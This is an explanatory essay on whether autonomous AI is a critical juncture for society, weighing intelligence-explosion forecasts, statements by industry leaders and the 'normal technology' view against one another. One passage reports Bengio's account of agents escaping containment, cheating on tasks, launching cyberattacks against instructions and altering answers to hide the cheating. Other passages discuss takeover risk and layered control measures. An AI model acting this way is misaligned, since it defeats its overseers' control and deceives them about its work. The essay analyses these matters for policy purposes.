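# Is the arrival of autonomous AI a decisive turning point for society?

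## What the claim says and how a turning point is defined

An AI agent, or autonomous AI, is an artificial-intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps with little human direction. Such systems now carry out long tasks that people used to do themselves or supervise closely. The turning-point claim is roughly that the next few years are unusual because what happens in them will decide whether autonomous AI strengthens society or destabilises it. The outcome would depend on the rules that governments and companies write and on developers' progress in alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers, its users and society intend. People born later would live with the result.

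*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in the debate over AI and human extinction, holds that early technical, organisational and ethical decisions will shape AI's later course. Its example is a choice developers already face. They can publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that outsiders can run and alter the model, as Meta and DeepSeek have done, or they can keep the weights and sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) focuses more on dependence. It argues that changing course gets hard once investments, office routines and markets rely on a particular AI infrastructure, so evaluation should come before then.

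Both statements are weaker than the popular version. It is close to a truism that early choices "shape" a technology, but the claim that they *decide* whether society becomes stronger or unstable goes much further, and many informed people reject it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes the disagreement as one about whether AI will follow the precedent of electricity and computing. If it does, progress would be steady and regulation would gradually take hold; otherwise, the familiar tools of government could stop working quite quickly.

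### From answering to acting

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and drew four properties from them. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity covers the number of steps, choices and trade-offs involved in reaching a goal. Generality is the range of domains in which the system can work. All four come in degrees, so it is usually more useful to ask how much of an agent a system is than whether it is one.

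For autonomy they propose six levels, adapted from the scale that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system does by itself | What the person in charge does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Nothing beyond what the person dictates | Everything |
| A.1, restricted | A single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
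| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks | Supplies input on the critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Oversees the system outside those circumstances |
| A.5, full | All tasks | Exercises no oversight or control |

The scale measures how closely people supervise a system, not how competent it is. A clumsy program that runs unsupervised rates A.5, far above a brilliant one that needs approval for every step. Autonomy is therefore partly something people grant. A company can raise a system two levels in an afternoon by removing an approval step, without changing the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy is undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its alignment is robust and its capabilities are significantly limited.

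When an AI system acts instead of answering, people have less chance to catch its mistakes. In their example, one version of a financial adviser recommends trades and another executes them on the market, for millions of dollars. The two might run on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes, but somebody can notice a bad recommendation before acting on it, whereas a bad trade has already happened. Safeguards for a system that acts therefore have to limit what it may do beforehand or provide a way to undo the damage afterward. Software that needs no approval is also not limited by the number of decisions people can approve in a day.

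Kasirzadeh and Gabriel try to capture this by combining the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in: simulated, mediated (where a human has to turn the output into action) or physical. A system with modest powers over physical things gets the same efficacy level as one with larger powers that must go through a person. The scheme is helpful, but it leaves out much of what present agents do. An agent that places a market order, deletes a database or sends ten thousand emails isn't working in a simulation, needs no human go-between and moves no physical object. For the turning-point claim, such actions belong with the physical ones, because their effects persist and nobody can simply reset them.

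### Stronger or less stable, by what measure

"Strengthen" and "destabilise" are not obviously opposites on one scale. Much of the argument about AI's effects on society comes from people using different measures, at least five of which are relevant.

- Living standards: what a typical household can afford after inflation, along with its health and free time. Average income alone would hide a case in which a few owners of AI companies take most of the gain.
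- Employment: how many people who want work have it, at what pay, and how long those who lose a job take to find another.
- Security: losses from war, crime, sabotage and accidents, including the rare very large ones.
- Self-government: whether voters can remove those who rule them, and whether a responsible official can in practice overrule an automated decision.
- The capacity to absorb shocks, or resilience: how far essential services fall when something fails, how quickly they recover, and whether institutions then correct what went wrong.

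These measures can easily move in different directions. A country that hands its electricity grid, hospitals and tax office to AI agents might grow richer every year while fewer and fewer of its people could run them by hand. AI would have raised its living standards but made it less resilient, and people might not find out until the agents failed. So a forecast that AI will "strengthen society" needs to specify the measure and the date, and should probably also specify who would benefit.

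### A bend in a curve is not a juncture

People often call the present an inflection point. In mathematics the phrase has a narrow meaning: a point where a curve changes the direction of its bend, so that growth which had been speeding up starts to slow down, or the reverse. The standard S-shaped curve of technology adoption,

$$f(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}},$$

has one at $t_0$, when adoption reaches half of its ceiling $K$. Growth is fastest there. Yet nothing gets decided at $t_0$. The same ceiling and the same rate $r$ govern the curve before and after, and someone who knew both at the outset could have drawn the whole thing. (A pure exponential, incidentally, has no inflection point at all, which makes trouble for anyone who says that AI progress is exponential and has just reached one.)

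The claim about autonomous AI concerns choice, so the political science term "critical juncture" fits it better than "turning point". *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The agents here are people and organisations, not software. The period must be short compared with the process it sets off, so a decade can count as a juncture for an outcome observed a century later, but not for one observed the following year. The probability must be high compared with the times both before and after the period.

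Decisions made during a critical juncture start a path-dependent process, in which earlier steps make some later options easier and others harder, and so narrow the choices that follow. If AI made every coming decade as open and as consequential as this one, choices made now would matter a great deal, but this would not be a critical juncture because the openness would never end.

Capoccia and Kelemen also insist on specifying the unit of analysis, because a period can be critical for a country's party system without changing its form of government. "Society" is far too large a unit. The coming years might settle who is liable when an AI agent causes harm but nothing about elections.

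A tipping point also differs from a juncture. When causes build up slowly until they cross a threshold, the visible change may be sudden, but its probability was rising all along, and the final moment offers no special leverage. Someone acting just before the threshold might still have prevented the change, but so might someone acting ten years earlier, perhaps with less effort.

### Measuring how critical a juncture is

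To compare rival candidates, Capoccia and Kelemen use two measures. The probability jump is the rise in the outcome's probability across the juncture, with extra credit if the probability ends up close to 1. Temporal leverage is the length of the effect relative to the length of the juncture. They suggest one way of combining the two:

$$C = \frac{P_1 - P_0}{1 - \ln P_1} \times \ln\frac{T_1}{T_0}$$

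Here $P_0$ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, $P_1$ is its probability afterwards, $T_0$ is the length of the juncture and $T_1$ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome. The denominator equals 1 when $P_1$ is 1 and grows as $P_1$ falls, so a juncture that leaves the outcome uncertain scores lower. The logarithm on the right reduces the weight given to time. Without it, events in the distant past would always score highest, however little they had changed the probability of the outcome.

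This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the outcome is that an international agreement restricting what AI agents may do without human approval is in force at the end of 2071. The candidate juncture is the five years from 2027 through 2031. The chance of the outcome is 0.2 at its lowest and 0.7 when the juncture closes. The jump is therefore 0.5, and dividing it by $1 - \ln 0.7$, about 1.36, gives 0.37. The forty years that follow are eight times the length of the juncture, and $\ln 8$ is about 2.08. Multiplying 0.37 by 2.08 gives a score of 0.77.

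A smaller or slower change lowers the score. If the five years raise the chance only to 0.3, the score drops to about 0.09. If the chance rises from 0.2 to 0.7 over twenty years instead of five, twenty-five years are left until 2071, $\ln 1.25$ is 0.22, and the score is about 0.08. The odds of an agreement end up the same in the fast and slow versions, but telling legislators that these particular years are decisive makes much sense only in the fast one.

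Nobody should seriously compute such scores, as Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge. They offer the formula as an aid to thinking, because historians who argue over which moment mattered most already make these comparisons without admitting it. Their use of $T_1$ is also slightly inconsistent. They define it as running until the outcome occurs, but for Hitler's rise to power they compare a juncture of one month with the twelve years that the Nazi regime lasted. The invented example avoids this problem because its outcome is a state of affairs on a fixed date.

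More seriously for this question, the arithmetic does not account for why the probability moved. Imagine that the chance of an agreement rises from 0.2 to 0.7 because an accident frightens every government into the same response, and that no minister or company could plausibly have acted otherwise. The score is still 0.77, but by the definition this was no critical juncture, since choices made no difference. The score needs to be supplemented by a judgement about the alternatives. *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia's later survey of the field, lists what that judgement requires: who the key decision-makers were, which options were really available to them and not just imaginable, how close they came to choosing another, and what would probably have followed if they had. Historians can look for the answers in archives, but answers for 2026 are mostly guesswork.

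### Loosened constraints and new outcomes

Discussions of turning points often conflate the opening of possibilities with the use people make of them. *What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer, 2009) separates the two. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do or what chance can bring about. Productive conditions operate within that opening and generate the new outcome, which must then be reinforced after the opening closes. The spread of capable AI agents looks like a permissive condition because it unsettles job descriptions, liability law and the balance between large and small firms. A statute, a technical standard that most developers adopt, or a supply contract that a government cannot easily leave would be a productive condition.

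Much of the evidence that people offer for a turning point suggests only that old constraints have loosened. This includes fast progress in the models, alarm among officials and upheaval in some occupations. These developments don't show that anything durable is forming in place of the old constraints.

Capoccia and Kelemen point out that a critical juncture can end with the old order back in place. The period was still critical if change was possible and people seriously considered it but narrowly rejected it. This is why their formula starts from the *lowest* probability rather than the initial one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a parliament keeping control over how its police use AI is 0.9 before a crisis, 0.3 in the middle of it and 0.9 afterwards. The probability rises by 0.6 from its low point, which a comparison of before and after would miss.

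*Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (Collier and Munck 2017) instead defines a critical juncture as a major episode of institutional innovation that leaves an enduring legacy, so an episode without a legacy doesn't count. This definition is much easier to check, but only after a long wait, which makes it nearly useless to anyone who has to decide something this year. The 2007 definition is better for a question about the present, even though it relies on counterfactuals that nobody can verify.

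Collier and Munck distinguish a shock from the critical juncture that may follow it, and this distinction is useful under either definition. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, and the juncture, if there was one, was the changes to American law that followed. Similarly, the arrival of autonomous AI would be a shock. Whether a critical juncture follows depends on what institutions do, and large shocks sometimes lead to very little.

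### Four parts of the claim

Stated so that it could turn out false, the claim that autonomous AI brings a decisive turning point has four parts:

1. The effects on society are large.
2. More than one outcome is reachable.
3. Choices that people make in this period select among those outcomes.
4. The result is hard to reverse.

The definition of a critical juncture doesn't specify how large the effects must be, so their size has to be listed separately. For example, the two weeks in which a committee settles the shape of an electrical plug may be a clear case of a critical juncture for plug design, even if they have little effect on society.

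AI could transform society even if only one outcome were reachable, for example because competition between companies and states pushed everyone toward the same end. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney define a critical event as one that is both causally important and contingent, meaning that a well-specified set of expectations did not predict it. An event that was sure to happen can therefore be enormously important without being critical in their sense. They also name a rival explanation, in which many small and unexceptional causes push in one direction until they add up to something surprising. In that case, no single period determines the outcome.

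Several outcomes may be possible even if present choices have little effect on which one occurs. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue, in Capoccia's summary, that a major shock magnifies small existing differences between countries, which then diverge because of the institutions they had when it struck. If AI works like that, a country with honest courts and a competent civil service will probably benefit from it, and a country without them will probably do badly. The AI laws that each passes in 2027 will matter less than the choices earlier generations made in building its institutions.

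Irreversibility comes in degrees. The extreme is lock-in, a state that is very hard to leave even when people would prefer another. A later government could undo milder changes if it were willing to spend money or lose votes. The right advice about AI depends heavily on how reversible its effects are. Someone who expects AI to resemble electricity can agree that the effects will be large, that several outcomes are possible, and that today's decisions influence which one occurs, but still reject the claim. On that view, people who choose badly in 2027 will be able to see the damage and repair most of it in 2037.

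## The case that the next few years are decisive

People who think the next few years are decisive doubt that anyone will have a quiet decade to notice and fix a bad choice. Their most detailed argument is about the speed of an intelligence explosion, which is roughly a very fast rise in AI capability as AI systems do more and more of the research themselves. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate that AI could compress a century of technological progress into about ten years. Governments would face a century's worth of hard decisions in that time, with much the same parliaments, courts and human brains as now.

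### A century of progress in ten years

The calculation starts from how fast research effort grows. Human effort, meaning the number of researchers and how productive they are, rises about 4% a year. For AI, the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold. Developers can therefore run about 25 times as many equally able copies each year as the year before.

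The tenfold figure comes partly from prices. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) at its release in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. All these trends are rough estimates. In a related trend, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, but the 90% confidence interval for 2022–2024 runs from 1.5 to 11.8.

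MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI research effort grows 600 times faster than human effort. They get this figure by comparing annual percentage growth, where 25-fold growth in AI effort counts as 2,400%. This somewhat exaggerates the difference. AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every eighteen years, so the ratio of doubling rates is closer to 80, which is still enormous.

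The argument depends on AI reaching parity, the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades, and possibly well within one. They point out that models quickly overtook experts on PhD-level science questions, and that the length of the machine-learning tasks models could finish was doubling about every seven months. They concede that benchmarks leave out much of real research, such as choosing what to work on. But according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies by June 2026, so early parity looks much more plausible than it did when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote.

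MacAskill and Moorhouse sketch two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, training runs have stopped growing, but AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive one, it keeps rising 25-fold a year, helped by a software feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind their successors. Such a loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. They think the odds of that are about even, but the conservative scenario doesn't depend on the loop.

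More research effort doesn't buy progress in proportion. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones go, and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Economists commonly write both effects into one equation:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = a\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology $A$, $R$ is research effort, and $a$ is a constant. A positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find, and a $\lambda$ below 1 means that researchers crowd one another. With a model of this type, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that effort must rise about 600-fold over ten years, roughly doubling every year, to deliver a century of progress. (This 600 has nothing to do with the earlier one.)

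A simplified calculation that ignores crowding shows where such a number comes from. It assumes that a given total of effort produces the same progress however quickly the work is done. A hundred years of effort growing at 4% a year adds up to about 1,240 times the first year's effort. To reach that total in ten years, effort has to slightly more than double every year, and in the tenth year it is about 630 times what it was in the first. This result is so close to their figure partly by luck, since their model does include crowding. If crowding were so severe that a hundred times as many researchers got only ten times as much done in a year, effort would have to almost triple every year and would end up about 17,000 times higher, which is still less than the increase in the conservative scenario.

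The projected growth after parity is therefore much larger than the argument needs. (The paper once gives the conservative projection as ten-billion-fold, while its own table has ten million, but the smaller number is still ample.) The margin is smaller if AI progress slows sharply. The paper says total research labour would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed a hundredfold. That may be right, but a hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which multiplies effort less than ninefold in a decade, too little to produce a century of progress.

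The more serious objection is that research may be limited by things other than thinking. Drug trials take years, particle physics needs huge machines, and someone has to build the laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow an extra factor of ten for such obstacles and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that abundant AI labour would design better experiments and learn more from existing data, and that simulation could replace some physical tests. They also point out that average progress could be very fast even if medicine did not improve, provided that mathematics, computing and simulation-heavy biology advanced very quickly.

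That last reply preserves the number but somewhat weakens the conclusion. The century they imagine being compressed, 1925 to 2025, included penicillin, the atomic bomb and the oral contraceptive. A century of progress in mathematics and software alone would disrupt society less, or at least differently. Still, some of the dangers they fear, including surveillance, cyberattacks and automated persuasion, depend mostly on software.

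### Decisions that outrun the people making them

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster technological change would cause trouble because people and institutions would not speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. They imagine the Cuban missile crisis running ten times faster, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier. Equivalently, one can picture the decade as one in which technology advances at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

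MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important decisions of the period concern "grand challenges", which are developments whose handling greatly affects how good present and future lives are. These include AI takeover and new weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones. They also include the treatment of digital minds, claims on resources in space, the effect of AI on public reasoning, and the sharing of a vast increase in wealth. The two are partly responding to people who also believe in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) but think that everything depends on alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a perfectly obedient AI could still leave one person in charge of a country.

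Their reasons for expecting some results to last are fairly concrete. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders or change sides. An automated army trained to be loyal would remove that dependence, and its controllers could copy the loyalty unchanged into each new generation of machines. A country that claimed most of the accessible resources in space during a brief technological lead could keep its advantage after the lead ended. Treaties enforced by AI systems might bind both sides even after both regretted signing. None of these outcomes is certain, but each would be hard for a later government to reverse. The turning-point claim requires such lasting effects, and fast growth alone doesn't establish them.

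One objection is that most of this preparation can wait. If superintelligence turns out misaligned, preparing space law now is pointless, and if it turns out aligned, it can write better space law than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems, and see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that alters human preferences, both of which they expect to come late.

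For other problems, the help would arrive after the damage. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government or an AI company, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else hoped to consult. Some preparations also take years, however capable AI advisers become, because people have to negotiate treaties, wait for elections and learn unfamiliar subjects. Early agreements can also set lasting precedents. The last significant international agreement on outer space had stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years when they wrote, and they expected new agreements around 2027.

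MacAskill and Moorhouse's best argument is that the United States and China both have a reason to sign a sharing agreement now, while neither knows which of them will lead in superintelligence. A country that thinks it has a 20% chance of ending up with everything should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first fifth of an immense fortune is worth far more to it than the last fifth. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share, so the option expires. The argument depends more on uncertainty about who will win than on the exact pace of progress. It also requires each side to believe that the other would honour the deal, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

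### Laws on a slower clock

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer. In lines that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted, he calls the period ahead "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and says it is deeply unclear whether society is ready for the power it is about to receive.

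The June essay explains more fully why timing matters. Congress can take several years to pass a law. In about four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at leading companies, and Amodei thinks one or two more years on the same trend would probably bring powerful AI. On that schedule, a bill introduced when AI looked like a toy could take effect after AI had become a strategic weapon.

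Amodei says he held back from pushing for legislation as early as possible, despite the speed of AI progress, because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is easy to control, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to control. He reports that under Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the largest risks were not covered. A company can revise its rules much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. So in 2025 Anthropic backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents.

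He thinks the balance has now tipped. He points mainly to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) could endanger banks and infrastructure. He wants the United States to regulate such models somewhat as it regulates airliners. Independent testers would check the most powerful ones for risks in cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of any that failed. Public alarm has also made politicians unusually willing to act, which he calls a "window of opportunity".

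That is a better argument than simply appealing to urgency, since it explains why 2026 and not 2023. It also means the window depends partly on politics. Voters can lose interest even if the technology keeps advancing, and a second frightening incident could just as easily reopen the window later.

### Bengio, Hassabis and the belief that control is still possible

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, describes recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI in his September magazine article *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that in these incidents, agents from leading companies had broken out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks contrary to instructions, and altered their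 answers to hide the cheating.

Unlike forecast growth, these events have already happened. They show that developers do not fully control their present agents, but they don't by themselves show that the time left to fix this is short. To support that second claim, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use.

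For this to be a turning point, people must also still be able to reach a good outcome. Bengio told the Security Council that "the choice is still ours," and he has become more hopeful. He told Fortune (2026) in January that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, but work at LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safe AI, has since persuaded him that a solution exists.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for urgent action and described the present as "a pivotal moment in human history". He also spoke of a "precious window before AGI arrives" (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, and he thinks it is probably a few years away. In June, he said at an event hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026)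 that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster.

Hassabis bases his case for acting as much on uncertainty as on forecasts. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he writes that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it and that nobody knows what will happen. He proposes an American standards body, funded by the AI industry, which The Decoder compares to FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulator for brokers. Its tests would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

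### Agents that replace people or advise them

The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, sees a crossroads without forecasting an explosion of any kind. In *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025), he argues that companies can still choose between building agents that advise a person, who then decides, and agents that decide and act in the person's place.

In the full text, also published in Gulf Times, he gives three reasons to prefer AI advisers to autonomous agents. First, people learn and find purpose by making their own decisions. Second, autonomous agents would automate more jobs, which he thinks would end any hope of widely shared prosperity. The third reason, which he considers the most important, is about bargaining.

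In an invented example, a component costs its maker $60 and is worth $100 to a buyer, so any price in between leaves both better off. If the buyer's AI agent always walks away from a price above $61, the buyer gets nearly all of the $40 gain, provided the maker believes the threat and has no other customer. Few people have the nerve or the desire to bargain like that every day, but a company can train software to do it. If the maker then installs an agent that refuses any price below $99, there is no sale and both sides lose. Acemoglu compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses, but both die if neither swerves.

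He doesn't explain why a wrong choice here would be hard to undo, but his bargaining example suggests a reason. A company can put an approval step back as easily as it took it out, but if it went back to a human negotiator while its rivals kept their machines, it would get worse prices. Each firm might prefer that they all use AI only for advice and still refuse to switch first.

Acemoglu doubts that automation will be fast. In the roundtable *Who will actually thrive in the hybrid A.I. human work force* he called it "very unrealistic" to expect agents to do much of the work under human supervision, and added that it would be horrible if it were realistic. The first judgement has become harder to defend now that agents complete long tasks. By August 2026 he was telling Fortune (2026) that models were making genuine advances in coding and mathematics, and that he did not share the belief that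 everything would work out.

### Where the five cases part

The table lists what each argument assumes. The second column is the most useful for judging which arguments would still hold if progress were slower.

| | Why time is short | What would close the opening | What people should do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI matches human researchers, then keeps growing | A winner emerges, or precedents set | Agree to share power; limit takeovers; improve decision-making |
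| Amodei | Powerful AI may be a year or two away | Dangerous releases, or autocracies in the lead | Require tests; restrict chips; ally the democracies |
| Bengio | Agents already evade control, and safeguards lag | People lose control for good | License developers; demand proof of safety; sign treaties |
| Hassabis | AGI is probably a few years away | AGI arrives before anyone can test it well | Set up a standards body |
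| Acemoglu | Companies are choosing designs now | Firms come to depend on autonomous agents | Build advisers |

If parity came in 2060, MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges would still be worth reading, but the next few years would no longer be especially important. Amodei's and Hassabis's deadlines would no longer hold either. Much of what Bengio asks for would still make sense, because the incidents he cites are dangerous even without further progress in AI. Acemoglu's argument would hardly change.

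They disagree even more about remedies. Amodei argues that democracies should share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, because a country three years behind in AI could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour a strong lead for America and its allies, but they want the leader to commit in advance to sharing the gains with its rivals. Bengio told a council that includes both America and China that the race threatens every nation. Governments could try to restrict China's chips while negotiating with it, as they did with weapons during the Cold War, but each makes the other harder, and on their timetable governments would have few years to try both.

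They also disagree about whether AI development can or should be slowed, although all five think the deadline is near. In January, Amodei called the speed "inevitable". Bengio calls the race "the product of choices" by the companies and says that they could slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider slowing too, but they add a suggestion that many people who want a pause would strongly oppose, which is to start the intelligence explosion sooner so that it spreads over more years and its peak speed is lower.

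### Who benefits from the warning

Amodei and Hassabis run companies that sell the technology. Claiming that their product is about to remake civilisation may attract investors, and strict testing rules may burden small competitors more than large ones. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several investors praised the standards body. Such broad support from firms for their own regulator is a reason to read the details closely. However, Amodei notes that many in the industry regard public fear as a marketing problem, which suggests that the warnings are not clearly good for sales.

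The stronger answer is that people without shares in these companies make similar claims. Acemoglu and Bengio are university professors. Bengio raised the suspicion of a "marketing stunt" before the Security Council and replied that independent experts had validated the evidence of agents' misbehaviour. AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that LawZero, a laboratory for safe AI, got its CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. Public money does not make LawZero disinterested, because a laboratory for safe AI has its own reasons to stress danger. In October dozens of Canadian academics joined an international group of scientists in calling for better containment of AI models, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

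The claim with the strongest independent support is that present systems are dangerous and poorly contained. This is much narrower than the claim that the next few years will determine society's course. A scientist can sign a call for containment and still expect plenty of later chances to correct mistakes. Independent scientists also disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has said he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks to humanity.

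## The case that change will be gradual and correctable

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for expecting later chances to correct mistakes. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect very large effects, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of AI without drastic new laws or scientific breakthroughs. This is their median forecast, and they give no probabilities for it.

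"AI as Normal Technology" uses the phrase "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about AI's foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Someone could accept the description but doubt the prediction.

### Why faster invention need not mean faster change

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the technology's wider spread through society, with the changes in work and law that this requires. Each stage can move only so fast, and a breakthrough in invention does little to raise the limits on the later stages.

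Even invention takes more than thinking. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* lists as constraints the cost of computing, the need to collect data from people and the physical world, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. Products are slow to develop because companies have to build them on models whose output varies unpredictably. Code editors such as Cursor partly solved this by letting programmers check AI-written code at several levels of detail, but hospitals and law firms need a different solution.

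Users then have to learn what a product is good for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*). The last stage is the least predictable, because many people have to change together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

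The argument has a simple arithmetical core, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share $p$ of some process $k$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug takes twelve years to develop: four in the laboratory and eight in clinical trials. If AI makes the laboratory work a hundred times faster, the total falls to about eight years, so the overall speedup $S$ is only about 1.5. A reform that halves the length of the trials would also cut the total to eight years, without any AI. Doing both would cut it to about four.

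This contradicts MacAskill and Moorhouse less directly than it seems. They forecast a century of technological progress in a decade, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forecast how long people will take to adopt inventions. Laboratories could produce a century's worth of inventions by 2040 while hospitals are still installing those from 2030. The forecasts conflict most over inventions that can do damage before many people adopt them, such as a hacking tool or an engineered pathogen.

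### Control comes in degrees

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. The usual fear is that greater capability leads to greater power, and eventually to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they put their hopes in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and would limit AI's power instead.

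Kapoor and Narayanan say that discussion of control tends to focus on the extremes of trusting the model's own training and having a person approve every action. They think the second usually fails in practice, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor takes the business.

Engineers in other fields have many methods that lie between these extremes. An AI agent that orders medicines for a hospital could have access to the pharmacy's stock list but not to patients' bank details, which is the security principle of least privilege. A circuit breaker could halt all orders once spending passed a set amount. The system could hold each order for an hour so that a pharmacist could cancel it. A simpler and more reliable program could watch for odd patterns and call a person when it found one. Each of these methods limits what the agent can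 do, even if its values are bad.

They also expect companies to want control over their AI, because unreliable AI loses money. Among self-driving car firms, Waymo was cautious and now leads. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that social media didn't follow this pattern. When a car hits someone, the cause is fairly easy to trace, whereas researchers still argue over how recommendation algorithms affect users, and regulators have been slow to act. Harm from an agent that screens job applicants would probably be hard to trace too. They also exclude military AI, so their argument doesn't address MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about a dictator with an automated army.

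In the 2025 guide they wrote that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard." That now looks too confident. The agents that Bengio described to the Security Council came from leading companies with the money, skill and incentive to contain them, but the agents still got out. These failures suggest that building good layers of protection is hard, but they don't refute the idea of using several, since a second layer is there in case the first fails.

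### Policies for more than one forecast

Governments don't know whether to expect normal technology or superintelligence, and experts won't settle the question soon. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that would help in either case, or at least do no harm. Their main aim is resilience, which means acting before a shock to limit the damage, without having to predict exactly what the shock will be. The table applies their reasoning to four policies.

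| Policy | If AI stays normal | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| More technical expertise in government | Helps | Helps |
| Open release of models, several competing regulators | Spreads power and defensive tools | May make AI harder to control |
| Powerful AI only for a few licensed developers | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | Makes developers easier to monitor |

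They call the first two kinds of policy "no regret" and hope that people with very different forecasts can agree on them. They reject the last policy, which they call nonproliferation. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. With only a few models available, the products built on them would also share the same weaknesses, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

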